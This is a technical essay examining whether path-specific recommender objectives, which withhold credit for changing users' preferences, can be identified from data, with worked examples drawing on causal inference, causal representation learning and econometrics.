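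They also describe a hypothetical case in which the assumption fails for an ordinary reason. Researchers run a randomised trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, and then collect records on people outside the trial, who chose for themselves whether to take it. The drug can harm a patient's sight by setting off an immune reaction, and only trial participants have access to a clinic that treats this reaction.

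Some people are more inclined than others to accept medical care. Outside the trial, this inclination influences who takes the drug but has no other effect on eyesight, because there is no clinic. Inside the trial, the drug is assigned at random, and the inclination influences who accepts treatment at the clinic. So nothing confounds the drug and eyesight within either group. But the inclination connects the drug a person would have taken outside the trial to the eyesight she would have inside it, so the cross-world assumption is false. An analyst who recorded only trial membership, drug and eyesight could randomise people to all four combinations of membership and drug without detecting that the assumption is false.

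Readers and skimmers follow the same pattern. Their type determines their preferences after the default action and their response after the new one, but it does not confound preferences and engagement within either group.

Whether a graph is correct depends on the kind of causal model it represents. Robins and colleagues distinguish models whose assumptions could all be checked by some experiment from structural-equation models with independent background terms, which also make cross-world assumptions. In the example of readers and skimmers, a graph with only the action, preferences and engagement correctly describes experiments, but it is wrong as a structural-equation model because it omits whether a person is a reader or a skimmer. So a designer could have a graph that every possible experiment on its variables supports and still get the wrong score.

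Recording more about users before the action helps. If the designer knew who was a reader and who a skimmer, she could apply the mediation formula to each type separately, and it would correctly give 1 in the matched case and 0 in the mismatched one. The job-search researchers similarly adjusted for people's earlier depression, previous occupation and financial strain. Steen and Vansteelandt add that the treatment must not affect any of these variables, or one of them could be a recanting witness. The designer also cannot confirm that her list is complete, because experiments on feeds and preferences can give the same results whether or not a trait is missing.

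Personalisation can add a further difficulty, because a recommender needs the score for users similar to the one it is serving. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) gives a procedure that finds a formula for the effect within such a subgroup whenever one exists. It also includes an example of a graph with hidden variables in which the average effect is identifiable but the effect within a subgroup is not.

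### Computing the score in a simulator

Farquhar and colleagues reply that a designer can assume counterfactual independence in a simulated environment. A simulator can also run the same user twice from the same random seed, once with each action, and copy her preferences from one run into the other. The two runs give both values of S₁, so S₁ doesn't prevent the effect from being computed.

But the answer's accuracy depends on the simulator's equations. A programmer could write one simulator for the matched case and another for the mismatched case. Both would fit every experiment on real users equally well, yet they would return scores of 1 and 0. Fitting a simulator to more data of the same kind would not help the designer choose between them.

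The researchers also reply that although practical estimates will sometimes be inaccurate, even inaccurate ones remove the incentive to control preferences. They are right, so a designer does not need an identifiable effect to remove the incentive. She could even fill in preferences at random, and the recommender would have no incentive to change its users. But it would then choose posts to suit the random preferences, so she needs an accurate score if she wants it to serve her actual users.

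### Splitting the action into parts

Robins and colleagues propose replacing the counterfactual with an experiment that someone could run. In their example, smokers quit in a trial, and the question is how much of the reduction in heart attacks comes through lower blood pressure. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other components of cigarettes affect heart attacks but not blood pressure. Then smoking with a non-smoker's blood pressure is the same as smoking nicotine-free cigarettes. Once such cigarettes exist, researchers can give them to people and count the heart attacks.

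In the running example, the platform could likewise collect the cases missing from its logs by showing some people the mixed feed all week and then offering them a political post at the weekend. Among users with no prior interest in politics, 10% should click, which matches the score of 0.1 computed from the equations.

This requires that the week's posts affect the weekend click only by changing taste, and that the weekend offer does not change taste before the user clicks. If the platform can measure taste, a trial with all four combinations of week and offer could test both conditions in the population as a whole. For example, if a week of politics also made people tired of the subject, users with equal taste would click at different rates depending on their week. The trial cannot show that the conditions hold for each individual, because opposite effects on different people can cancel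 out.

A single message is harder to split into components. If a post reports that the local race is close, the same sentence makes someone want to click and changes what she expects to happen. A platform could test different headlines with the same article, but a headline also changes people's minds. Probably no message has a component that acts on preferences alone. An analyst can always draw two components on a graph, but as Robins and colleagues note, nobody can run the trial without knowing what those components are in the real world.

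Splitting the action also does not solve the two-step problem. In every arm of every trial, each user has one level of platform use, but the score requires her to have two. Robins and colleagues prove more generally that when a recanting witness has to take both of its values, the counterfactual does not correspond to any intervention on the components. The trial still measures what happens when people get one component without the other, but this is a different quantity from the path-specific score.

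### Changing the quantity

Another response is to replace the score with a similar quantity that is identifiable from data. In 2023, Díaz proposed replacing one of the witness's two values with a "recanting twin", a random draw from the distribution of that value. In the gripping-feed example, the designer would keep each user's actual level of use for the path to clicks and draw a level at random from the default distribution for the path to preferences. A heavy user would then have a 30% chance of developing the taste, and the score would be 0.6 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.264.

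That score is below the default feed's 0.3, so the designer would reject the gripping feed. But if the gripping feed puts nobody off, its true score is 0.36, and she should have accepted it. The policy baseline has a similar weakness. As Farquhar and colleagues define it, the designer draws a user's preferences from the distribution that a trusted policy would produce among users who start in the same state. These preferences are typical of such users, but may differ from the ones this user would have had under the trusted policy.

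Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, measured how often this kind of substitution misleads. They simulated 320 settings in four scenarios, with nonlinear relationships and paths that could help some people and harm others. Depending on the scenario, the substitute and the original effect differed in sign 5% to 43% of the time and gave different rankings of the paths 15% to 56% of the time.

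How often the two effects disagreed depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's two values, which nobody can observe. The percentages do not apply to the objective, which ranks actions instead of paths, but the cause of the disagreement does. The paper also shows that the two effects are equal in linear models where the witness does not change how much the mediator matters. The gripping-feed example does not meet that condition, because taste affects only heavy users' clicks.

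Two other papers from 2026 use proxies, which are measured variables that carry information about an unmeasured one. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, deal with a witness that nobody can record. Suppose that S₁ is how much attention a user gives the platform, and that the platform has only her number of sessions and her own estimate of the time she spent. Besides the usual conditions about confounding, the method needs four assumptions:

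- **Valid proxies.** Each proxy must relate to the other variables only in permitted ways once we hold the witness fixed. For example, the feed must not affect the user's time estimate except through her attention.
- **Completeness.** The proxies must vary enough to capture the variation in the witness. With discrete variables, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the witness.
- **Bridge functions.** There must be functions of the proxies that reproduce how the outcome, or the chance of treatment, depends on the witness.
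- **Cross-world independence.** Wu and colleagues keep this assumption, so their proxies do not replace it.

In *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that the analyst can record the witness but not some common cause of all the variables. They apply the method to American birth records to ask whether prenatal care prevents premature birth by reducing pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. The witness is smoking, because care may prompt women to quit, and quitting may affect both pre-eclampsia and premature birth. Proxies stand in for unrecorded causes such as violence and discrimination. Here too they assume cross-world independence, this time with the unmeasured causes held fixed.

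Both papers identify an effect in which the witness has the same value on every path. For the recommender, this means using the actual S₁ for both clicks and preferences, and cutting only the feed's direct effect on preferences. The path from the feed through heavy use to taste stays open, so the recommender can again benefit from changing what its users like. The gripping-feed example has no direct effect to cut, so the score is the full 0.6, the same as for an ordinary recommender.

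| S₁ used for clicks | S₁ used for preferences | Score of the gripping feed | Identifiable with independent background terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Default | 0.12 to 0.36 | No |
| Actual | Random draw from the default distribution | 0.264 | Yes |
| Actual | Actual | 0.6 | Yes |
| Default | Default | 0.3 | Yes |

The last row amounts to marking platform use as delicate state too. This closes every path through preferences and removes the witness, but the gripping feed then scores the same as the default because it gets no credit for the regular users it wins. A designer who chose this row would give up the credit for loyalty that Farquhar and colleagues kept, and would have to do the same for every other robust variable through which a feed can change what people like.

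## Whether the arrows can be learned when beliefs and values are measured

Suppose the recommender's designer can measure, without error, how likely each user thinks it is that the local election is close (B) and how much the user cares about close elections (V). The designer marks V as delicate state and leaves B robust, so the recommender gets credit for changing beliefs but not values. To compute the path-specific score, the designer still has to know whether B influences V, V influences B, or something else influences both.

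### Graphs that fit the same data

The main evidence of a causal graph in data is conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among people who match on the third, knowing one does not help predict the other. If the feed changes beliefs and only beliefs change values (A → B → V), then feed and values are correlated across all users but independent among users with the same beliefs. The reversed chain, V → B → A, produces the same pattern.

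Graphs over the same measured variables are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. This happens exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders, which are pairs of arrows pointing into one variable from two variables that are not connected to each other. Without experiments or assumptions about the form of the equations, no amount of data can distinguish the graphs within an equivalence class.

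When A, B and V are all connected to one another, there are no conditional independences, so all six possible acyclic graphs are equivalent. If the platform assigns feeds by coin flip, neither beliefs nor values can cause the feed, which eliminates four of the six. The remaining two differ only in the direction of the arrow between B and V.

Randomising the feed also rules out any common cause of the feed and the user's state, but not a common cause of her beliefs and values. Her friends or upbringing can still shape both what she believes about local politics and how much she cares about it, whichever feed the coin gives her. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a similar limit in the data that companies use to train language models. Medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers, so expertise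 affects both the prompt and the rating. Assigning prompts at random removes the influence of expertise on the prompt, but not on the rating.

Sometimes randomising the feed settles the direction of the arrow between beliefs and values. If the data show that feed and value are independent among users with the same belief, the natural explanation is that the feed acts on values only through beliefs. The alternative graphs could produce this pattern only if several effects cancelled exactly, a coincidence that researchers usually rule out with an assumption called faithfulness. But this method works only if the feed has no direct effect on values, and a designer who worries about manipulation has reason to expect one.

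### Three graphs and two different credits

Suppose that the platform has randomised the feed and measured B and V. Among users who got feed A, both variables are normally distributed with mean A and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The reward is B + V. The political feed (A = 1) raises the mean of each variable by 1 compared with the mixed feed (A = 0), so its total effect on the reward is 2. At least three sets of equations fit:

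- In the belief-first graph, B = A + noise with variance 1, and V = 0.5A + 0.5B + noise with variance 0.75.
- In the value-first graph, V = A + noise with variance 1, and B = 0.5A + 0.5V + noise with variance 0.75.
- In the hidden-cause graph, an unmeasured variable H with mean 0 and variance 0.5 affects both, so B = A + H + noise and V = A + H + noise. Each noise term has variance 0.5.

In the belief-first graph, V has mean 0.5A + 0.5A = A, variance 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and covariance 0.5 with B. The value-first graph gives the same values by symmetry. In the hidden-cause graph, each variance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the covariance is the variance of H, which is 0.5. Means, variances and covariances determine a joint normal distribution, so all three graphs imply the same distribution of B and V for either feed.

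If the mixed feed is the default action, the objective sets V to the value it would have had under the mixed feed, which averages 0, and lets B respond to the actual feed. The mixed feed scores 0, so the credit for the political feed is the average of B when A is 1 and V keeps its default value.

| Graph | Average of B with V at its default value | Credit | Credit withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief first | 1, because B does not depend on V | 1.0 | 1.0 |
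| Value first | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hidden cause | 1, because the feed does not affect H and B does not depend on V | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the value-first graph, half of the change in belief happens because the feed made people care more. Perhaps people who care about an election persuade themselves that it is close. The objective gives no credit for that half of the change either. If another action, such as making pages load faster, earns 0.75 without affecting B or V, the recommender should prefer the political feed in two of the graphs and the faster pages in the value-first graph.

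Besides the three graphs, the designer could consider one with both an arrow from V to B and a hidden common cause. The credit is then 1 − β, where β is the effect of V on B. Any β fits the data if the hidden cause contributes a covariance of 0.5 − β, so the credit could be any real number. She can narrow the range by assuming that caring more never makes people think an election less close, and that the hidden cause does not push beliefs and values in opposite directions. Then β is between 0 and 0.5, and the credit is between 0.5 and 1.

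Even a designer who knew that the belief-first graph was correct would have two further problems. One is that she might accept the path from the feed through belief to value, because a user who learns that the election is close and comes to care about it has responded to information. But the objective of Farquhar and colleagues also cuts the arrow from belief to value, so the recommender gets no credit for the user's response. If the designer cut only the direct arrow from the feed to V, the credit would be 1.5 in the belief-first graph and would stay at 0.5 in the value-first graph and 1.0 in the hidden-cause graph, so all three would now differ.

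The other problem is that belief becomes a recanting witness, as platform use did in the gripping-feed example. This doesn't matter if the reward is a sum, because the average of a sum depends only on the average of each term. If the reward were B × V, which is closer to how people weigh an uncertain benefit, experiments alone could not determine the score.

### What would orient the arrow

The most direct method is to change one variable and see whether the other moves. The three graphs make different predictions:

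| Graph | Change in V if everyone's B goes up by 1 | Change in B if everyone's V goes up by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief first | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value first | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hidden cause | 0 | 0 |

Cooper and Velasquez cite a result by Eberhardt and colleagues that n − 1 interventions are enough, and sometimes necessary, to find the graph of n variables. With three variables, the designer would need to intervene on the feed and on either belief or value. But this count assumes no hidden common causes. If she allows for them and changes only beliefs, she may not learn the credit. If values respond, the credit must be 1.0, because values cannot also cause beliefs in an acyclic graph. If values do not respond, the value-first and hidden-cause graphs both remain possible, and they give credits of 0.5 and 1.0 respectively.

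So the experiment on values is the informative one, but it is also harder. A platform can try to change people's beliefs by showing them a reliable poll, even if the poll has side effects. It is unclear how a platform could change how much someone cares about elections without also changing her beliefs, or whether this is possible at all.

An easier method is to look at the order in which beliefs and values change. If the platform measures everyone daily and beliefs change on Monday but values only on Wednesday, the change in values cannot have caused the change in beliefs. However, if both change between one survey and the next, the surveys don't show which changed first. A hidden cause can also change one before the other, making it look as if the first caused the second. For example, an argument with a friend might change a user's estimate of the race the same evening and how much she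 cares about it over the following month. The surveys may also affect users' values, since someone who has to rate the importance of an election every day may start to find it important.

The arrows may also change over time. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) describes a farm where irrigation makes the soil wetter in the dry season but has no effect in the rainy season, because the soil is already saturated. A method that learned from two rainy days would find no link between irrigation and soil moisture. Measurements from a quiet month might mislead a platform about election season in the same way.

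Assumptions about the form of the equations can help identify an arrow's direction without experiments. Suppose that, for users of the mixed feed, B is +1 or −1 with equal probability and V is 0.5B plus noise, which is +0.87 or −0.87 with equal probability. The variances and covariance are nearly the same as before, but the noise is no longer normal. In the true direction, the size of the noise doesn't depend on B. If an analyst assumes the wrong direction and predicts B as 0.5V, the errors are about 0.32 in size when V is ±1.37 and about 1.18 when V is ±0.37. An analyst who assumes that noise is independent of the cause can therefore reject the wrong direction.

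She must also assume that there is no hidden common cause and that the effect of belief and the noise add together. The second assumption is awkward for psychological quantities because their scales are largely conventional. Nobody can say whether the step from "care a little" to "care somewhat" is as large as the step from "care somewhat" to "care a lot". Relabelling the answers can therefore make an additive effect non-additive without any change in the users.

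### Extracting the graph from a capable agent

A designer who can't run these experiments might hope that a sufficiently capable recommender has already learned the arrows, so that she only has to extract them. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the idea with a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that it makes a cold room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after such rewirings would need to track what each mechanism does.

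The changes in the theorem are local interventions, which apply a fixed function to a variable regardless of the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or flipping it. The agent knows which intervention is in force and responds with a policy. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best policy's. If regret is zero under every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all decision problems of the kind the theorem covers, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect the utility. If regret is small but not zero, they determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the regret and which may miss weak arrows.

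The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. In an example from Ceriscioli and Mohan, an agent earns 1 if it guesses a binary variable Y correctly. When someone sets another variable, X, to 0, Y is 0 with probability 0.7, so the agent guesses 0. Now suppose someone sets X to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 1. Y is then 0 with probability 0.7q, and the agent switches its guess when this falls below 0.5, at q = 5/7. An observer who sees the switch can divide 0.5 by 5/7 to recover the 0.7. Repeating the procedure with X set to 1 gives 0.1, so X must be a cause of Y.

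The theorem has five premises, and they fit the recommender unevenly:

- **The variables are given**, and they include every common cause. The agent need not observe them all, but it must cope with interventions on each one. In the example above, that includes H.
- **The utility function is known.** The platform wrote the recommender's reward, so this premise holds. Levine notes that without it the same behaviour would fit many combinations of a goal and a model of the world.
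- **The best policy depends on the environment.** Otherwise, an agent could do well everywhere without learning anything.
- **Regret is low under all mixtures of local interventions**, including those that change V and leave B's own mechanism intact.
- **The agent's decision does not influence the utility through the environment.** A recommender violates this premise because its feeds change B and V, which determine its reward.

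Richens and Everitt expect that the last premise can be dropped, since its main role is to simplify the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. But the algorithm in the workshop version of their paper takes as given which variables the decision directly affects, all the arrows among those variables, and the probabilities that govern them. The feed directly affects both B and V in all three graphs, so this information includes the arrow the designer wants to learn.

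Their extension to decisions over time relaxes this requirement. The designer needs to know only about the variables that a decision affects within the same time step. If this week's feed doesn't change beliefs and values until next week, the designer can start without knowing the arrow between beliefs and values. The algorithm still needs the agent's optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions, including those on V.

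Richens and Everitt offer their theorem partly as an answer to people who doubt that designers can obtain the causal models that incentive analysis and similar safety methods require. The answer works if the agent's competence is already established. The main obstacle here is establishing that the recommender does well when values change separately from beliefs. Someone must either observe such a change or have some other reason for confidence. If the designer could produce the change herself, she wouldn't need the recommender, because she could hold V at 0, compare the two feeds, and see whether the reward differs by 1.0 or 0.5.

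Training a better recommender on the existing data would not help either. Suppose something has fixed V at 0, and the recommender must choose between the political feed and the faster pages, which are worth 0.75. The political feed is worth 1.0 in the belief-first and hidden-cause graphs and 0.5 in the value-first graph. Choosing the political feed therefore loses 0.25 if the value-first graph is true, and choosing the faster pages loses 0.25 if either of the others is. The recommender could not have learned from its training data which graph is true. Richens and Everitt make the general point that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify.

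Levine also describes a companion theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel that applies to agents whose actions do change the environment. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can extract from its policy the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. But these probabilities are the same under all three graphs, because each graph implies the same joint distribution of B and V after each feed. Even extracting them perfectly would therefore give the designer only what she had already measured.

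Even if every premise held and the designer learned the arrow between B and V, she would still need a cross-world assumption whenever the reward is not a simple sum.

### Asking experts

People who build causal graphs often ask a subject expert for help. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) turns this into a statistical procedure. It starts with many candidate graphs that an algorithm has produced from observational data. For a chosen pair of variables, an expert says which one directly causes the other, or that neither does. The procedure then gives more weight to the graphs under which that answer was more likely, and selects the next question whose answer is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the whole graph.

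The method allows for the expert's mistakes by using a statistical model that gives the probability of each of her answers under each graph, with parameters that set how reliable she is. In tests on artificial graphs, protein signalling data and a benchmark of human gene perturbations, the procedure settled on a graph faster than with other ways of choosing questions, and it recovered the directions of effects better. It also remained competitive when the expert departed from the assumed model in several realistic ways.

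To apply the procedure to the arrow between B and V, a designer with no other information would give the belief-first and value-first graphs a probability of 0.5 each, because they fit the data equally well. If an expert who is right 80% of the time says that beliefs cause values, the probability of the belief-first graph rises to 0.8. If a second, equally reliable expert agrees, it rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The average credit for the political feed is then about 0.97.

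That movement from 0.5 to 0.94 depends on the 80%, which the designer has to supply, and on the assumption that the experts' errors are independent. None of it comes from measurements of users. Two psychologists who learned from the same textbook may make the same mistake. A laboratory can perturb a gene and check what an expert said about it, which gives some idea of her reliability. Nobody has a similar record of successful predictions about what happens when values change and beliefs do not.

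The three possible answers also leave out the hidden-cause graph. An expert who believes in it would have to answer that there is no direct arrow. But Bonilla and colleagues assume that the graph includes all common causes, so the resulting graph could not explain why B and V are correlated among users of the same feed. They acknowledge this limit in a footnote, where they say that they treat the graph as encoding causal assumptions and do not claim that observational data alone identify its causal meaning.

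A language model could stand in for the expert. Cooper and Velasquez use one to choose experiments, and they argue that a model trained on text absorbs a rough idea of what causes what, because text is full of causal claims. They assume the graph is already known from experts or earlier studies, so their system does not have to find it. A model trained on a lot of writing about beliefs and values could probably suggest an answer about the arrow between them, but that answer would come from what people have written, so the designer would still be relying on human judgement.

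Experts may also disagree about what the variables mean. Suppose a user learns that the next council will decide whether to cap rents, and she starts following the local election closely. One expert might say that a new belief has changed her values, and draw an arrow from B to V. Another might say that she always wanted an affordable home and has only learned that the election affects her chances of getting one. On that view, her values have not changed, and a measure of V that went up was picking up something else.

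## Whether the preference variable can be recovered from behavioural data

A platform has only a record of each user's behaviour, such as which posts she opened, how long she read and when she left. Causal representation learning aims to infer from such records the latent variables that produced them and the causal links between those variables. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) divides this into two tasks: inverting the mixing function, which is the unknown function that turned the latent variables into the record, and finding the causal graph among the recovered variables.

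### Different variables behind the same behaviour

Suppose belief (B) and value (V) are independent across users, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The platform records how long each user reads about politics (X₁) and how often she checks the polls (X₂), both relative to the average. The true mixing function is X₁ = B + V and X₂ = 2B + V.

An analyst who sees only X₁ and X₂ could propose a different pair of latent variables by rotating the first pair through about 53 degrees:

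- B′ = 0.6B + 0.8V
- V′ = −0.8B + 0.6V

B′ and V′ are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and they reproduce the record as X₁ = 1.4B′ − 0.2V′ and X₂ = 2B′ − V′. With either pair, X₁ has variance 2, X₂ has variance 5, and their covariance is 3. Every other angle gives another pair that fits equally well.

The choice of pair changes what the path-specific objective rewards. Let the reward be X₁, and suppose a feed raises V by 1 and leaves B alone. If the designer holds V at its default, the feed gets no credit, as intended. If she instead uses the rotated pair and takes V′ for the user's values, she sees B′ rise by 0.8 and V′ by 0.6. Holding V′ at its default then credits the feed with 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, more than its entire effect on the reward. Randomising the feed would not expose the mistake, because the rotated model also fits the experiment if the feed affects both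 B′ and V′.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that recovering separate factors from unlabelled data is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the models and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models to examine common assumptions in the field.

Causal arrows between the latent variables add another ambiguity. In the belief-first graph of the previous section, a user's value under the mixed feed is 0.5B plus noise. An analyst could treat that noise as the second latent variable, and the graph would then have no arrow between the two. "Value" would then mean how much a user cares beyond what her beliefs predict. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) write in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that there is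 "no hope" of recovering the latent variables and their graph from a single dataset, so they assume that the analyst has several.

### One or two interventions for each variable

Their theorems use perfect interventions, which override all of a latent variable's usual causes and draw its value from some new distribution.

The first theorem covers two latent variables. It requires one dataset without interventions and, for each variable, one dataset with a perfect intervention on that variable alone. The analyst does not need to know which intervention hit which variable. Given some further conditions, these three datasets determine the graph and both variables, up to relabelling and rescaling. Relabelling means that she can tell the variables apart only by their places in the graph. Rescaling means that she may recover an invertible function of a variable, such as its cube, instead of the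 variable itself.

The second theorem covers any known number of latent variables. The analyst needs two different perfect interventions on each variable and must know which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable. She no longer needs a dataset without interventions. The result still holds only up to the same relabelling and rescaling.

An example shows the reason for the pairs. Suppose an experimenter draws every user's V from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is 0 in one dataset and 1 in another. For each pattern of behaviour, the analyst divides its frequency in the second dataset by its frequency in the first. The mixing function and the mechanism for B are the same in both, so they cancel, and the ratio is exp(V − 0.5). The analyst can compute this ratio without knowing the mixing function, so she has recovered V on an unknown scale. The comparison rules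 out the rotated pair, because the same experiment would have had to change B′ and V′ at once.

*General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) removes the need to know which interventions share a target, but still requires two perfect interventions per variable. Removing that need matters because *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets up to relabelling. One perfect intervention per variable is enough if the mixing function and the latent causal model are linear, according to the review in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026).

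Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the two-variable case on 50 artificial processes. They fitted a separate model for each possible graph and assignment of interventions. In most cases the correct model fitted new data best, and only the correct model recovered the latent variables.

### The conditions, applied to users

For a recommender, rescaling does no harm. If a designer has recovered the cube of V, setting the cube to its default value also sets V to its default value, so the path-specific score is unchanged. The conditions of the theorems are harder to accept:

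- **Each intervention hits one latent variable.** Nobody has measured the variables yet, so the designer has to know this from some other source, and a single post tends to change several things at once.
- **The interventions are perfect.** To intervene perfectly on values, someone would have to give users values that no longer depend on their beliefs.
- **The number of latent variables is known.** Two is a convenient number for an example, but nobody knows how many a real user would need.
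- **No hidden common cause connects the latent variables.** Any such cause has to be added as another latent variable, with interventions of its own.
- **The mixing function is invertible and the same in every dataset.** Two users with different beliefs or values must therefore always differ somewhere in the record. When two different changes could explain the same click, as with the election clip, the theorem applies only if the rest of the record would show which it was.

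Recovery is less complete if the second condition is relaxed to allow soft interventions, which change how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them. Most things a platform can do to people's values are probably soft interventions. With linear mixing, these recover each latent variable only up to mixing with its parents, the variables with arrows into it. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) allows interventions on several variables at once, and one of its theorems recovers each variable only up to mixing with all its ancestors, which are its direct and indirect causes. Neither result determines which of a variable's ancestors are its direct causes.

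In the belief-first graph with a reward of B + V, a designer who uses soft interventions may recover V + cB, for some unknown c, instead of V. If she holds that mixture at its default and lets belief respond, the political feed earns a credit of 1 − c. The correct credit is 1, which requires c = 0. With c = 0.5 the credit is 0.5, and with c = −0.5 it is 1.5, the same as if she had cut only the direct arrow from the feed to values. Because the interventions do not determine c, they do not determine the credit.

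A weaker form of recovery might still be enough. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes block identification, which recovers groups of latent variables without separating the variables inside each group. A designer who recovered one block containing all of a user's values and another containing all the user's beliefs could compute the score without identifying the individual values. However, the boundaries between blocks depend on the interventions, which may not separate values from beliefs.

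### Hidden states in econometrics

A related result from economics needs no experiments. In *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, Hu and Shum (2008) consider a person who makes a choice in every period, based partly on a state that she knows and the researcher does not. The state changes over time and may respond to her earlier choices. Hu and Shum prove that five periods of data on many such people determine how the hidden state evolves and how it affects behaviour. Four periods are enough if both relationships stay the same over time.

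Suppose a user's taste this week is the hidden state, and her taste last week affects this week's behaviour only through this week's taste and last week's recorded behaviour. Then among users with the same recorded behaviour this week, any link between their earlier behaviour and next week's behaviour must run through their current taste. Hu and Shum show that this link breaks down into components, one for each value of the hidden state, and that each component is the distribution of next week's behaviour among users with that value.

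Several conditions can fail for a recommender. The hidden state is a single number, which would have to represent both a user's beliefs and their values. The observed data must also be rich enough to reflect every difference in that state. Hu and Shum point out that this condition fails if the state varies continuously and the data consist only of discrete observations, such as clicks.

A well-known model of a bus depot manager, who decides each week whether to replace an engine, illustrates the point. In one version, the hidden state affects only how much the manager gains by keeping the old engine, and the conditions for recovering that state fail. In the other, it affects how many miles the bus runs, and most of the conditions should hold. A user's values resemble the hidden state in the first version, because they affect her choices and may leave no other trace. Reading time might supply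 the continuous signal that clicks lack, if it varies with taste.

The designer could instead assume that taste has a few discrete levels. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models* (Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister, 2014) proves that data can then determine even the number of levels. Among other conditions, each level must produce a different distribution of behaviour. If a user who has changed her mind about the race behaves exactly like one who has come to care more about it, the method puts both in the same level.

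Recovering the hidden state is also not enough to recover what people want. To obtain utilities, Hu and Shum assume that people choose optimally over an infinite horizon, and that the researcher knows how heavily they discount the future and the distribution of the random shocks to their choices. Hu and Shum also set the utility of one option to zero in every state. For a recommender, that would mean choosing a reference post and assuming that no feed ever changes how much anyone enjoys it.

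### Finding a variable and naming it

None of these methods determines what the recovered variable represents. In Hu and Shum's result, the values of the hidden state have no particular order until the researcher picks a rule for ordering them, such as by the median of next period's outcome. Hu and Shum list several things the state could represent: workers' beliefs about how well an occupation suits them, the profitability of a patent, or, in the bus example, the manager's health, the weather or the road conditions. Their slides on the same result apply it to a firm's productivity and a consumer's beliefs about brands. The mathematics is the same in every case, and the economist uses knowledge of the setting to decide what the state represents.

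Causal representation learning also leaves the recovered variables unnamed, and the missing names affect the score. Suppose a designer has met every condition and recovered two variables, Z₁ and Z₂, with an arrow from Z₁ to Z₂ and the strengths from the previous section's example. If Z₁ is belief, the graph is belief-first and the political feed earns a credit of 1.0. If Z₁ is value, the graph is value-first and the credit is 0.5. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no further interventional data can settle which label belongs to which variable, because for any relabelling, an equally simple set of interventions would have produced the same observations.

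A designer who recovers more latent variables has more ways to mark the wrong ones as delicate state. With ten variables, the designer would have 1,023 possible groups to choose from, and each would give a well-defined objective.

The designer could narrow the choice with outside evidence, by asking users how important the election is to them and seeing which variable best predicts their answers. This would rule out many candidates, such as tiredness or the time of day, but the best predictor could still be a belief, as with the user who began following the election after learning about the rent cap. An experiment known to change only what people care about would identify the preference variable. But to recognise such an experiment, the designer would already have to know which changes in a person count as changes in her values.

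### Learning preferences from clicks

Carroll and colleagues made the main attempt to learn preference dynamics from the kind of data platforms keep, and they supplied the label by making an assumption about how users choose. In their model, a user has a hidden internal state that includes her preferences and everything else that affects her future behaviour. The recommender shows her a slate (a list of items), she picks one, and her internal state then changes in a way that depends on the slate.

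The researchers trained a neural network on past slates and choices. At each step, the network outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. A fixed choice rule uses that distribution to predict which item she will pick, and training compares the prediction with her actual choice. The training data include no preferences, so the output counts as a preference only because the choice rule takes it as input.

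They explain in an appendix why they could not also learn the choice rule. A standard method for learning both parts of a hidden-state model assumes linear dynamics and a known number of dimensions, and they expected neither assumption to hold for real users. They add that earlier work on preference shifts had assumed users' full dynamics, so assuming only the choice rule was an improvement.

Whether preferences can be recovered from behaviour depends heavily on the assumed choice rule. Under the kind of rule used here, the log-odds of picking one item over another equal the difference between the user's scores for the two items, multiplied by a number that measures how consistently she follows her tastes. Suppose a user picks the political post over the cooking post 73% of the time, and a month later 88% of the time. The log-odds have doubled from about 1 to about 2. Her preference for politics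 over cooking may have doubled in strength, or she may have become twice as consistent. Her choices between these two posts are compatible with both explanations, so the analyst's conclusion depends on what is assumed about her consistency.

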